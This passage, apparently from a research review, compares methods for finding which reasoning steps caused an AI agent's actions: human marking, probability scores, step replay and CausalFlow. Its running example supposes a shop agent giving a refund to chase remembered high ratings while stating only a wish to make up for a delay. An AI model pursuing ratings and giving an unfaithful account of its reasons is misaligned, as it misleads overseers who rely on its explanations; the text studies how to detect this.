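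Five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed most to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was among them 94% of the time, compared with 81% for removing one sentence at a time. But the test used only eight records, and human judgements of what probably mattered measure plausibility rather than fidelity. The step scores also depend on order. If two steps contain the same information, the first gets most of the credit, even if the agent would have acted on either.

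*Why2Speak* shows another limit. When the action was a single word, speak or stay silent, its probability was close to 1 whether the reasoning was present, missing or corrupted, so measures based on probability could not detect any contribution from the reasoning. Qian and colleagues' method has more text to measure when the action is longer, such as a command with several details.

A more direct test is to change a step and run the agent again from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this repeatedly and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Shah points out that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. Shah also notes that language models asked to find the responsible step in a benchmark of failures were right only about 14% of the time. The replay method found the right steps in artificial examples with known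 causes, which is a weaker test than real failures.

*CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several corrected versions of it leads to success. This test is useful for repairs, but a late correction can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier, so the step whose correction fixes the failure may not be the one that caused it.

### What each approach can establish

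The refund shows how the approaches differ. The agent might write that it wanted to make up for the delay.

| Approach | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The aim that the agent states | Whether that aim affected the decision |
| Counterfactual test of the account | Whether the agent admits to a factor that changed its decision | Influences that nobody tested |
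| Probability scores | Which earlier text made the refund more likely | Whether the agent would have given a refund anyway |
| Replay with a changed step | How often the agent gives a refund without the memory | What the agent was trying to achieve |

The outside methods can test the agent's explanation. If removing the memory usually prevents the refund, an explanation that mentions only the delay is unfaithful, however reasonable it sounds. If removing the news of the delay does not change the decision, the stated reason is wrong as well as incomplete.

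None of these tests fully settles reward consistency. The memory of high ratings suggests that the agent was pursuing ratings, but remembered ratings are not the same as the training reward. To check the stated aim, a researcher would also need to know the training reward and vary what the agent could gain, for example by telling it that refunds no longer affect its ratings. Such experiments need a simulated shop, because each replay in a real shop could issue another refund.
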